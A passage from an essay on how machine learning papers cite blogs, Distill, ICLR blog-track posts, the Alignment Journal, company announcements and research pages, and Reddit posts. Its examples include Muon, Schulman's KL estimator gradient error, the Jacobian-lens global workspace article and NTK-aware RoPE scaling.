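- *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a company's language model, has one entry for the post and another for the code. It gives January 25, 2026 as the date of access to the post, which tells readers that the version cited included the credit to Carlson.
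- Shen and colleagues and *MALT* (2026), a paper on a variant of Muon, both add "6(3):4" after the address, as if the blog were a journal with volumes and issues.

The blog has no volume 6. Two papers are unlikely to have invented the same numbers independently, so both probably copied the entry from a common source, such as an academic index that had misread the page. The error makes the post look more like a journal article than it is, but there is no sign that this was deliberate.

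Most of these papers cite the post to credit Muon's inventors and to specify the method. Liu and colleagues also rely on it for the coefficients, the momentum setting and the intuition behind the method, but they ran their own tests before claiming that Muon works for large models.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, is similarly careful. It cites Jordan's post for the Muon optimizer but calls the evidence from large-scale deployments "anecdotal". The paper compares AdamW alone with a combination of AdamW and Muon in a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, and adopts the combination, which gave steadier gradients (a volatility of 0.077 against 0.191). The pilot made it less risky to follow a blog post, though steadier gradients don't necessarily mean a better model.

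This trust probably came more from having code that was easy to test than from Jordan's reputation. Anyone with the hardware could install Muon and compare it with AdamW in an afternoon. Some researchers have also adopted methods from pseudonymous Reddit users, so a known author is evidently not essential when the code works.

### Explanations and opinions

Papers also cite blog posts that contain no new method. The author's reputation matters more for these posts because there is nothing to run. Chris Olah's *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015) uses diagrams to explain long short-term memory, a network design for sequences such as text. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published the design in 1997. A paper can cite the 1997 article for the method and Olah for an explanation or a diagram, in which case its results don't depend on Olah being right.

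Lilian Weng's blog, *Lil'Log*, surveys research on subjects such as agents built from language models. Each post includes a BibTeX entry formatted as a journal article, with the site's address in place of the journal's name. A survey like this is convenient to cite when introducing a subject, but it is poor support for a particular finding, because the citation credits Weng instead of the researchers who did the work, and the citing paper can repeat any mistake in the summary.

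Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. DeepMind's 2022 paper on Gato, a single network that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm, cites the essay for this historical pattern.

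Papers can reasonably cite Sutton's essay for his opinion, but it doesn't prove that the pattern is general, because it discusses a few well-chosen cases and doesn't count the exceptions. Peer reviewers might have asked for such a count, though adding it would probably have made the essay longer and less quotable.

### A blog formula that papers misapplied

A mistake involving a formula from John Schulman's personal blog spread even though Schulman is well known and the code is simple. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed ways to estimate the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they use the KL divergence as a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier reference version.

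For an output sampled from the model, let *r* be its probability under the reference version divided by its probability under the current model. The obvious estimate of the divergence is *k*₁ = −log *r*. Schulman's alternative is *k*₃ = (*r* − 1) − log *r*, which has the correct average because *r* − 1 averages zero over the model's outputs. *k*₃ is also never negative and tends to vary less from sample to sample than *k*₁.

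GRPO, a popular language-model training method from a 2024 DeepSeek paper, adds the estimator *k*₃ to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, many other papers use the same estimator. The overview refers to Schulman's post only by its web address.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. The correct gradient weights each sampled output by −log *r*, but differentiating *k*₃ while holding the samples fixed gives a weight of 1 − *r*. The two weights are almost equal when *r* is close to 1. But if training has made an output ten times as likely as it was under the reference version, *r* is 0.1, and the weight is 0.9 when it should be about 2.3. The weight from *k*₃ never exceeds 1, so the penalty is too weak on the outputs whose probability training has raised most.

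*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that *k*₃ gives a biased gradient in both the loss and the reward, while *k*₁ in the reward gives a correct one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that another estimator, *k*₂ = ½(log *r*)², has the correct gradient when the samples come from the current model, even though its value is biased. It proposes combining the value of *k*₃ with the gradient of *k*₂.

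Schulman's formula estimates the value of the divergence correctly. The mistake was to assume that a good estimate of the value would also give a good gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, traces the correction to a 2025 paper by Tang and Munos, and reports in November 2026 that nearly every implementation of GRPO still gets the gradient wrong.

The error went unnoticed for some time even though people could run the code and often reused it, probably because a model can improve on its task even when the penalty is too weak. A speedrun might also have missed it, since it measures how fast a model learns, not whether each term in the loss works as intended. People found the error by checking the derivation, which a good reviewer might have done.

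## Distill and other reviewed web formats

Distill, an online journal of interactive machine learning articles, tried to give web writing the standing of a journal paper. Chris Olah, who wrote a blog post explaining LSTMs, founded it with Shan Carter, a colleague at Google Brain, and it launched on March 20, 2017. Distill (2021) explains that the founders thought institutions undervalued good explanations and visualisations because these weren't "real scientific publications", and that a journal could change this. Four years after the launch, its editors no longer believed it could. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether journal status changes how people receive web writing.

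### What Distill added to a web article

A Distill article looked like an unusually polished blog post. In the journal's launch announcement, *Distill*, steering committee member Michael Nielsen (2017) hoped that readers would be able to change models and test hypotheses inside an article.

Like an ordinary journal, Distill had an ISSN, the registered number that identifies a periodical, and its articles had DOIs. Google Scholar listed the articles, and Nielsen expected this to help authors receive academic credit.

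Distill handled its reviews on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Authors put each submission in a repository, which they could keep private. According to Distill's instructions to authors, an editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether the article suited the journal. Peer review then took about one to three months, with the comments written as GitHub issues, the threads programmers use to report bugs. If Distill published the article, it made the whole repository public, including the reviews. Readers could then open issues too, and Distill could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author didn't deal with it. Readers can also raise objections in the comments on a forum post, but there is usually no editor who can attach an unanswered objection to the text.

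Distill vetted its articles much more strictly than a personal blog does, but it didn't apply the same process to everything. It reviewed its earliest articles informally, before it had a written policy, and it could publish editorials without peer review if it labeled them as such.

Distill also gave authors far more help than journals usually do. Distill (2018) reported that its volunteer editors could work 20 to 80 hours on one article, because few researchers had the necessary design skills. Authors often put in more than 100 hours themselves. This effort sometimes improved the research as well as the presentation. While building an interactive diagram for an article on momentum, an optimization technique, Gabriel Goh found gaps in the reasoning behind it.

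One Distill author wrote in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) of often learning as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers. The author also valued the journal's openness to qualitative results, which are hard to publish elsewhere without a table of winning scores. A contributor is likely to judge Distill favorably, but the point about qualitative results concerns what other venues accept and doesn't depend on Distill's quality.

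### The 2018 citation figures

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers, which averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a commercial index of citation rates. They called the comparison "somewhat unfair", because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential papers.

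One or two popular articles can also dominate an average of 12, and the editors didn't give figures for each article. Journal Citation Reports draws on a narrower set of publications than Google Scholar does, so comparing a Google Scholar average with its rates would make Distill look more highly cited than it is relative to other journals.

The figures show that authors were willing to cite articles that existed only as web pages, but not that having an ISSN and peer review earned those articles more citations. Distill also had well-known editors, put tens of hours of work into some articles and had over a million readers in little more than a year. Any of these could have brought citations to an unreviewed blog.

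Citations of Distill articles are in one respect easier to interpret than citations of forum posts. Distill refused work substantially similar to something published elsewhere, and it did not want to look like the host of an "accompanying blog post" for an arXiv paper. As a result, most Distill articles had no arXiv version that could be cited instead, which is also true of the Muon post.

### Why the editors stopped

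On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement. Its main conclusion was that publishing in a journal like Distill did little to change how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. More liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in such a journal didn't persuade more conservative ones.

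The editors were well placed to judge because they had worked closely with authors for years. They had also founded the journal on the opposite belief, so they had no obvious wish to reach this conclusion. But they were exhausted and about to stop, and it is easier to close a journal if its status wasn't helping anyone.

Distill's editors could not observe how an author's career would have gone if the same article had appeared on a personal site, and the announcement doesn't report any survey of authors or hiring committees. People who depended heavily on conventional credit may also have avoided Distill, in which case the editors would have seen few of the careers that journal status could have affected.

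Their division of institutions into liberal and conservative also leaves out those in between. A department might admire an article but have a form that asks for peer-reviewed publications, and an ISSN could be enough for the article to count. Four years may also be too short for a conservative institution to recognise a new journal.

The editors' conclusion is about institutional credit, such as hiring and promotion, so even if it is right, it is weak evidence about citations. A hiring committee may never read an article and has to rely on its venue, so journal status could matter a great deal there. It could matter very little to an author citing the article, who has usually read at least part of it and needs it for a particular sentence.

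A better test would compare Distill articles with others in the same style that appeared outside the journal. The editors pointed to articles that David Ha and collaborators published on standalone websites using Distill's free template, including one on world models, networks that learn to simulate an environment. Olah's later work at Anthropic, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, is similar. A researcher could match the articles by author, subject and year and compare their citations, but would have to allow for other versions, such as the world models article on arXiv.

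The editors gave several other reasons for stopping:

- **Effort.** They came to think that the main obstacle to more Distill-style articles was the amount of work and the rare mix of scientific and design skills involved. A journal could not remove that obstacle.
- **Conflicting roles.** An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to accept or reject the article. Distill dropped mentoring from its review policy in 2018, but in 2021 the editors said that each article still required significant work.
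- **Appearance of favouritism.** Few people could write such articles, and many of those who could were editors. Critics took the editors' articles as a sign of corruption, even when an independent editor had made the decision, and Distill held back several that it thought valuable.
- **Burnout.** All the editors were volunteers with other jobs, and several burned out. As they tired, reviews became slower and more like those of a typical journal.

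The editors concluded that most such work should be self-published. They thought informal review by colleagues was often faster and more useful than a journal's, because the author has a reason to organise it quickly and the readers want to help someone they know. They were unsure how well peer review catches errors. They had come to believe from their own discussion articles that reviewers work much harder on a paper that matters to the field, so they favoured concentrating review on important or controversial work. Popular forum posts already get something like this in their comments, but posts with few readers don't, and the editors' proposal would do little for them.

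### Journal article or web page?

Each Distill article ends with an "article" BibTeX entry that gives "Distill" as the journal and includes the DOI. Copying this entry produces a reference that looks like any other journal reference, but an author who writes the reference by hand might give only a title and a web address. There seems to be no count of how papers from 2025 and 2026 cite Distill articles, so it is unclear which form is more common now.

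Such a count would be easy to misread, because the form of a reference probably depends mostly on what was available to copy. A journal-style reference doesn't show that the citing author thought the work had been reviewed, since some papers cite even the Muon post that way. Distill's own BibTeX entries don't show whether a work was reviewed either. The hiatus announcement is an editorial, which Distill could publish without peer review, but it has a DOI and the same kind of entry as a research article.

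The purpose of each citation would be better evidence. If papers cited Distill articles to support factual claims but comparable blog posts only for background, that would suggest that peer review or journal status had some effect.

### ICLR's blogpost track

ICLR began accepting blog posts at its 2022 conference, and its 2026 call was for the fifth round. The organisers' argument resembles the one behind Distill. They wrote that the best technical blogs come mostly from established researchers, such as Lilian Weng, or from companies that can pay designers. Other researchers need publications and get little credit for a blog post, so ICLR offered to make the post a publication. ICLR received over 60 submissions in the first round and accepted 20, which is more than Distill had published by August 2018.

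ICLR also presents the track as a response to problems with conference papers. Competition for places encourages researchers to oversell their results, and the number of papers makes it hard to keep up. A post can summarise earlier work or point out its shortcomings without claiming a new result.

ICLR's *A more open process* asks authors to submit an anonymous post by opening a GitHub pull request, a proposal to add files to a shared repository. Software then builds the web page. Review is anonymous on both sides, as it is for NeurIPS papers, though ICLR says this assumes good faith. Reviewers look for clear teaching, new theoretical or practical insights, and attempts to reproduce or extend experiments. The 2026 submission deadline was December 7, 2025, and the organisers planned to announce decisions on February 21, 2026.

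Unlike forum voting, anonymous review keeps the author's reputation from affecting the decision to accept a post, as long as the anonymity holds. Reputation can still affect later citations, because the post is published under the author's name.

The track's scope has widened. In its 2024 *Call For Blogposts*, ICLR asked for posts on subjects recently published at a leading conference and required authors to declare conflicts of interest. The Muon post would have been a poor fit for that call, since its main purpose was to introduce a new method. In its 2026 call, ICLR also invites new interpretations of existing techniques and discussion of wider issues such as reproducibility. A critical forum post about a well-known paper could plausibly become a submission under either call.

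ICLR treats accepted posts as proceedings of its blog track and provides a sample BibTeX entry, which formats a post as a conference paper in the proceedings "ICLR Blog Track". The 2022 sample has a stray bracket that would make BibTeX lose the author and title, so anyone who copied it had to fix it. Shortening the proceedings name to "ICLR" makes a post look like a main-conference paper, though the two are reviewed differently. Nobody seems to have counted how often papers cite these posts or how many of those citations keep the word "blog".

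Distill's experience suggests that ICLR's blog track will do little for authors at conservative institutions, which can distinguish it from the main conference. But machine learning departments already respect ICLR, whereas Distill had to build its own reputation. The track also avoids much of the work that wore out Distill's editors, because its reviewers judge finished posts once a year and don't spend weeks redesigning diagrams.

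### The Alignment Journal

People in alignment research have long discussed starting a journal. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal on the Alignment Forum, argued that it can be hard to get deep feedback on work that appears only on arXiv or the forum. One commenter doubted that reviewers would provide it, because the only useful reviewer comment they had received when publishing in physics pointed out a typo in an equation.

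MacKinlay and Riedel announced their alignment journal in March 2026, in *An alignment journal coming soon*. It was for foundational work that they think conferences serve badly and that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets. The journal first invited selected authors to submit. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on October 22 that anyone could submit. Around that date, the journal's website listed four papers under review, which together had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

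The founders think that forum feedback is uneven and that only the most popular posts get deep expert review. Their main remedy is to pay reviewers. The Alignment Journal's plan gives a possible formula. For a paper of *p* pages, reviewed *w* weeks before a four-week deadline, a reviewer would earn, in dollars,

*q*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

where *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and *a* is 1 for the reviewer who also writes a public summary and 0 for the others. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders had already tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards.

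The public summary appears with the accepted paper and describes what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. In an example from the 2025 conference, the reviewer of a decision theory paper warned that readers hoping for novel mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", and explained why the conceptual work was still useful. Authors who can't accept a summary may withdraw their paper. Under the plan, reviewers are anonymous and their discussion is confidential until acceptance, when the journal publishes their names by default. The journal also lists papers under review so that researchers can volunteer to review those that interest them, much as on a forum, but editors decide who is qualified.

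The Alignment Journal's plan calls Distill's account of its closure "well taken", and the journal's founders have avoided some of Distill's problems. They don't intend to support interactive articles, and they have hired staff for software and operations. But it was Distill's editors who burned out, and the plan pays reviewers but not editors. It is meant to protect editors by giving them less to do, for instance by having a reviewer write the summary.

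Conflicts of interest may also recur, because alignment is another small field in which editors and authors know each other. The journal allows a member of its advisory board to act as an ombudsman for complaints about editors. Payment adds a new difficulty, because the founders worry that outsiders will see it as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money".

The journal will have a registered identifier and give its papers DOIs, as Distill did. These identifiers should make alignment work easier to find and cite, whatever institutions think of it. If Distill's editors were right, identifiers alone won't provide the "institutional legitimacy" that MacKinlay and Riedel say forums lack. The summaries might do more, because an outsider can read a specialist's reasons without knowing the journal's reputation. Distill's reviews were public too, but readers had to search a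 GitHub discussion to find them.

Many forum posts will be ineligible for the Alignment Journal. Its acceptance rules exclude benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They also exclude reports of what researchers found inside a model, unless the paper makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Distill was unusually open to qualitative results, many of which the Alignment Journal would probably reject without review.

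An eligible forum post must usually become a preprint first, because the journal requires a version on arXiv, which has its own moderators, or on one of four other repositories. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't qualify. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow. A forum post could therefore end up as a post, a preprint and a journal article, and the editors want readers to treat the article as the definitive version. If later authors do so, publication in the journal will increase citations to the research but reduce citations to the original post.

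## Company announcements and laboratory web pages

AI companies publish three kinds of documents on their websites, and a count of citations to those websites combines them all. Product announcements introduce a new model. Technical reports and system cards describe how a company trained and tested a model, usually with scores. Research articles present findings about how models work, some of which apply to other companies' models. A paper usually cites an announcement to identify the model it used, a technical report to give the score the company reported, and a research article to support a scientific claim.

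### Product announcements

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT in a short web post. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. It had used the same method for InstructGPT, an earlier model, with some differences in data collection. For ChatGPT, trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The post lists several weaknesses, such as plausible but wrong answers, and contains no test scores. OpenAI credits the training with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" without giving a figure, so a paper that makes this claim needs a better source.

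*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement in a typical form, "OpenAI (2022). *Introducing ChatGPT*", followed by the URL. Its reference list also includes the peer-reviewed InstructGPT paper, which is the better source for the training method. OpenAI thanks dozens of people by name in the announcement but lists itself as the author, so none of them gets credit for the citation.

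OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement has changed since 2022. It now opens with a notice that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially since then", and the reference gives no access date. This hardly matters when a paper cites the post only for ChatGPT's release date. But OpenAI has used the name for many different models, so readers can't tell which one was tested if a paper names only "ChatGPT" and cites only this post.

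*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) compares how well seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can estimate people's knowledge from their communication logs. Its citations are more precise, with a separate reference for each model. These references only need to identify the models, because the paper runs its own tests, but its descriptions of the models read like advertising. It credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "state-of-the-art performance on software engineering", which its experiments don't test. It also calls the model Anthropic's "latest" of its kind, which will stop being true when Anthropic releases another.

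Papers often have to cite company announcements. When a company keeps a model's weights and training data private, it is the only source for what the model is and how it was trained. An author who thinks the announcement is mostly marketing still has to cite it, much as a chemist has to name the supplier of a reagent. A large number of these citations is therefore not evidence that researchers trust companies more than they trust forum authors. Better evidence would be researchers choosing to cite a company when they had another source for the same fact.

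### Technical reports and system cards

OpenAI published its report on the language model GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), on its own website and not on arXiv. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the text of millions of web pages, then tested it on tasks for which it had no specific training. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it scored 55 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It matched or beat three of the four systems in the comparison without using CoQA's 127,000 or more training examples.

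The report looks like a conference paper, but no conference or journal published it, and citing authors don't agree on what to call it:

- *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives "OpenAI blog, 1(8):9".
- *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives "OpenAI blog, 1(8)".
- *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) gives "OpenAI technical report" and links to a Semantic Scholar record.
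- *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) gives "Technical report, OpenAI".

The "blog" entries are wrong because OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a separate blog post and its blog has no volumes or issues. The volume and issue numbers probably spread through copied entries, as those for the Muon post did. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* also cites a real company blog post, the announcement of the Qwen2.5 models, and gives it a month and a web address but no volume.

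These labels could distort a comparison between blogs and forums. GPT-2 is among the most cited models in the field, so a program that searches reference lists for the word "blog" would count many citations of a technical report as citations of blogs. A program that searches for links to OpenAI's website would miss all four entries above.

A paper that repeats the CoQA score repeats OpenAI's measurement of its own model. Other researchers can check the score because OpenAI later released GPT-2's weights. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* goes further and retrains the 124-million-parameter version from random weights, then compares the result with llm.c, an open-source reproduction. With a closed model, outsiders can usually rerun a benchmark through the company's paid service, but they can't find out whether the questions were in the training data.

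Companies now often also publish a system card or model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether models refer people to professional help after they disclose mental health problems, cites the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with public weights. The entry lists a lone semicolon as the second author and splits the name Lily Liu in two, apparently because it was imported automatically and nobody checked it. The citation is presumably there to identify a model, which doesn't require believing the scores in the card.

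### Research articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has published research on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* website since 2021. The site continues a series of articles from Distill. No journal reviews the research posted there. Papers cite it for its findings, so the site is more comparable to the Alignment Forum than a product announcement is.

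The Transformer Circuits Thread publishes finished papers alongside preliminary notes and monthly updates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the June results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". If a reference gives only the site's name, readers can't tell which kind of work it cites.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2021 article in the usual form, giving the authors, title, "Transformer Circuits Thread" and year. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds "1(1):12" to its entry for the same article and recommends the site as "foundational research". Neither entry mentions Anthropic, so a reader who doesn't know the Thread could take it for an independent journal. *The Ignition Index* (2026) avoids this by writing "Transformer Circuits Thread / Anthropic" for a 2025 article about one of Anthropic's models.

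Some Thread articles also have arXiv versions. "Emergent introspective awareness in large language models", by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, appeared on the Thread in October 2025 and on arXiv in January 2026. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites the arXiv version. Its reference list therefore dates Lindsey's work to 2026 and another paper on the same subject to 2025, although that paper came out two months after the Thread article. Authors evidently cite arXiv versions in place of the originals even for articles from a well-known company laboratory, so doing the same for a forum post doesn't necessarily show distrust.

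*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites Thread articles, LessWrong posts and Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro in a single reference list. Most of the team works at the AI company Goodfire or the MATS research programme. The paper builds on the Thread's work and also criticises it. One Thread article took a method for tracing a model's computation and extended it to attention layers, which move information between words. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the extended method didn't find working parts that span several attention heads, the units that make up such a layer. They treat the article much as they would a journal paper. They also thank several Anthropic researchers for technical discussions, so the two companies seem to review each other's work informally.

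### A recent laboratory post

On July 6, 2026, Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models*, a blog post for general readers that links to a long Transformer Circuits Thread article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. By September, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) had cited the full article as "Transformer Circuits Thread, July 2026". Citing the article instead of the blog post is the sensible choice for a scientific claim.

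The article looks for things that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, takes a layer's internal activity *h* and gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score:

scores = *U* · norm(*Jh*)

*J* is a matrix that measures how a small change in *h* affects the model's later output, averaged over many texts. The norm step rescales the result, and *U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The directions the lens picks out, which the researchers call the J-space, account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

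The researchers then edited the J-space while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading a Spanish passage, replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's currency before the euro, but it kept writing in Spanish. The researchers concluded that deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space but routine prediction mostly doesn't.

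Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their remarks as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the article, questioned the researchers over several rounds, and the researchers revised the draft partly in response. One concern was that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that the 25 concepts formed only about six coherent ideas.

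Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He was persuaded that models have a working memory of this kind, but not by every detail. He took no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. Four philosophers and AI welfare researchers found the case for a workspace inconclusive.

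This was closer scrutiny than most conference papers receive, but Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could reject the article as a conference can.

Other researchers have continued the testing. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that pass their input through the same layers several times. In one model, prompted to describe a big match without naming the sport, the lens detected several candidate sports before the model settled on rugby. Goodfire repeated an earlier Thread method on a simple mechanism and largely confirmed it, but saw hints that different versions of the tool might break down a computation differently.

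Papers can now cite these replications for the claim that some language models have a J-space. Anthropic's own report is still the only source for the results on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because outsiders can't inspect that model's internal activity.

### Self-interest, reputation and access

One objection to citing company pages is that the company has a commercial interest in their content. It can choose tests on which its model does well and leave out failed experiments, and no editor will ask for the missing results. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, add that commercial incentives can shape which questions a whole field studies. They also worry that errors will lead to corrections and retractions less often if companies stop publishing at conferences.

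*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) compares studies of AI coding tools, whose results can differ widely. GitHub, which sells the Copilot assistant, found that developers finished tasks 55–56% faster with it. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, 16 experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they had expected to be 24% faster. METR tested experienced developers on mature code and GitHub's study didn't, so the difference isn't necessarily due to GitHub's commercial interest. Companies also sometimes publish unwelcome results. Google, which sells AI coding tools too, reported in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases.

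Defenders of company research can reply that laboratories have reputations to protect and better access to data. Gnewuch and Ruas report that some researchers see Big Tech's involvement as a sign of excellent methods. An Anthropic team that published false results about open models would probably be caught, and would lose standing with the researchers it wants to hire. The company's access to its own models also lets it run experiments that nobody else can.

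Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. Reputation mainly discourages claims that others can disprove. Privileged access matters most for claims about closed models, which others can't easily test, so reputation gives readers the least protection on the claims for which they depend most on the company. A company's reputation can also affect how readers judge its employees' forum posts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of affiliation from that of venue.

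### Citations of papers with Big Tech funding

The best figures on how researchers cite company-funded work come from a December 2025 study by Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, which covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used Scopus, a bibliographic database, to extract each paper's funders from its acknowledgements, and focused on 2018 to 2022. The h5-index in the table is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a group's papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each.

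| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. This calculation favours small groups, because doubling the number of similar papers less than doubles the index. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median industry-funded paper still has almost twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding.

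Funding type explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance, but the usual measure of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8%.

The evidence that industry-funded research is insular is also weak. The share of citations from industry-funded papers that went to other industry-funded papers was only 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. Papers in the other two groups had a stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

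The study covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so its results can't show how much weight researchers give to a company's web page. The high citation counts could come from better equipment, well-known authors or useful software such as PyTorch. The study may also have put some company research in the wrong group, since a company's own staff might not acknowledge any funding in their papers.

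Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry's share of conference papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites, and give OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an example. If so, studies of conference papers will miss a growing part of what companies publish.

### Source tiers in 2026 reviews

Two 2026 reviews of AI-assisted programming rank their sources explicitly, and both put company material low. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, sort 123 sources into these tiers:

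| Tier | Sources |
|---|---|
| High | Peer-reviewed papers, independent research reports, newspapers and magazines, older literature |
| Medium-high | Preprints |
| Medium | Technology journalism and blogs |
| Low | Vendor publications (16 sources), community sources and lists (5) |

They treat statements by key figures separately, as good evidence of what the person said but not of whether it is true. When they cite a vendor, they also mention its commercial interest, and they cite archived copies of web pages that might change.

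Farrag ranks 67 sources in four tiers. Peer-reviewed work comes first and preprints second. Structured industry reports come third, with a warning about sponsorship where it applies. Vendor documentation is in the bottom tier with blog posts, which Farrag treats as evidence of what practitioners say, not as established findings.

Garousi and colleagues ranked sources partly by how much control the outlet has over its content, and put white papers in the top tier and blogs in the bottom one. Michels and colleagues rank blogs above vendors. Outlet control doesn't account for conflicts of interest, because a company can check every sentence of an announcement and still leave out the bad results.

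Both rankings are the judgement of one team working on software engineering, and neither places alignment forum posts. Michels and colleagues might class such a post as a blog or as a community source, which would rank it either above a company announcement or level with one. They also use vendors for basic facts despite the low tier, taking the dates in their chart of model releases from vendor announcements and Wikipedia.

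## Social media threads and discussion boards

Reddit is probably the closest comparison to an alignment forum, because anyone can join, many people use pseudonyms, and readers vote on posts and raise objections in the comments. Readers of a Reddit post often know only the author's username, whereas readers of a company's web page at least know which company published it. Machine learning papers have been citing one pseudonymous Reddit post for over three years, although its author later published a conference paper on the same method.

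### NTK-aware scaling

A language model trains on texts up to a fixed length, called its context window, and usually fails on longer ones. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, had a window of about 2,000 tokens. In June 2023, a user called bloc97 posted *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size* on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit board about running language models on one's own computer. The post showed how to extend the window by changing three lines of code, without further training.

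The method adjusts rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many models use to keep track of word order. RoPE arranges the numbers that represent a token in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If there are *d* numbers, pair *i* turns by this many radians per token:

θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

Here *i* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1, and the base *b* is usually 10,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slow ones do this for distant tokens. In a text longer than the window, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

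A team at Meta and a pseudonymous blogger, kaiokendev, had just independently proposed a remedy called position interpolation. To make the window *s* times longer, it divides every rotation speed by *s*. This keeps the angles within the familiar range, but it also slows the fast pairs, so the model has more trouble telling neighbouring tokens apart. Research on neural tangent kernels (NTK), a mathematical description of how networks learn, had found that networks struggle to learn fine detail when their inputs lack high frequencies. bloc97 therefore changed the base, which slows the slow pairs most and leaves the fastest pair as it was:

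*b*′ = *b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d* − 2))

For example, if *d* is 128 and the window is made four times longer, the new base is 10,000 × 4^(128/126), or about 40,890. The slowest pair turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed, as in position interpolation. A pair in the middle turns at about half its old speed, and the fastest still turns by 57° per token, which position interpolation would have reduced to 14°.

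The post included a graph of bloc97's test on 40 prompts of more than 12,000 tokens. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters predicted the text much better with the new method than with position interpolation. bloc97 had derived the formula "during lunch", was "too lazy to write a blog post", and offered to explain the derivation if enough people were interested. bloc97 had not tested fine-tuning but expected it to improve the results further.

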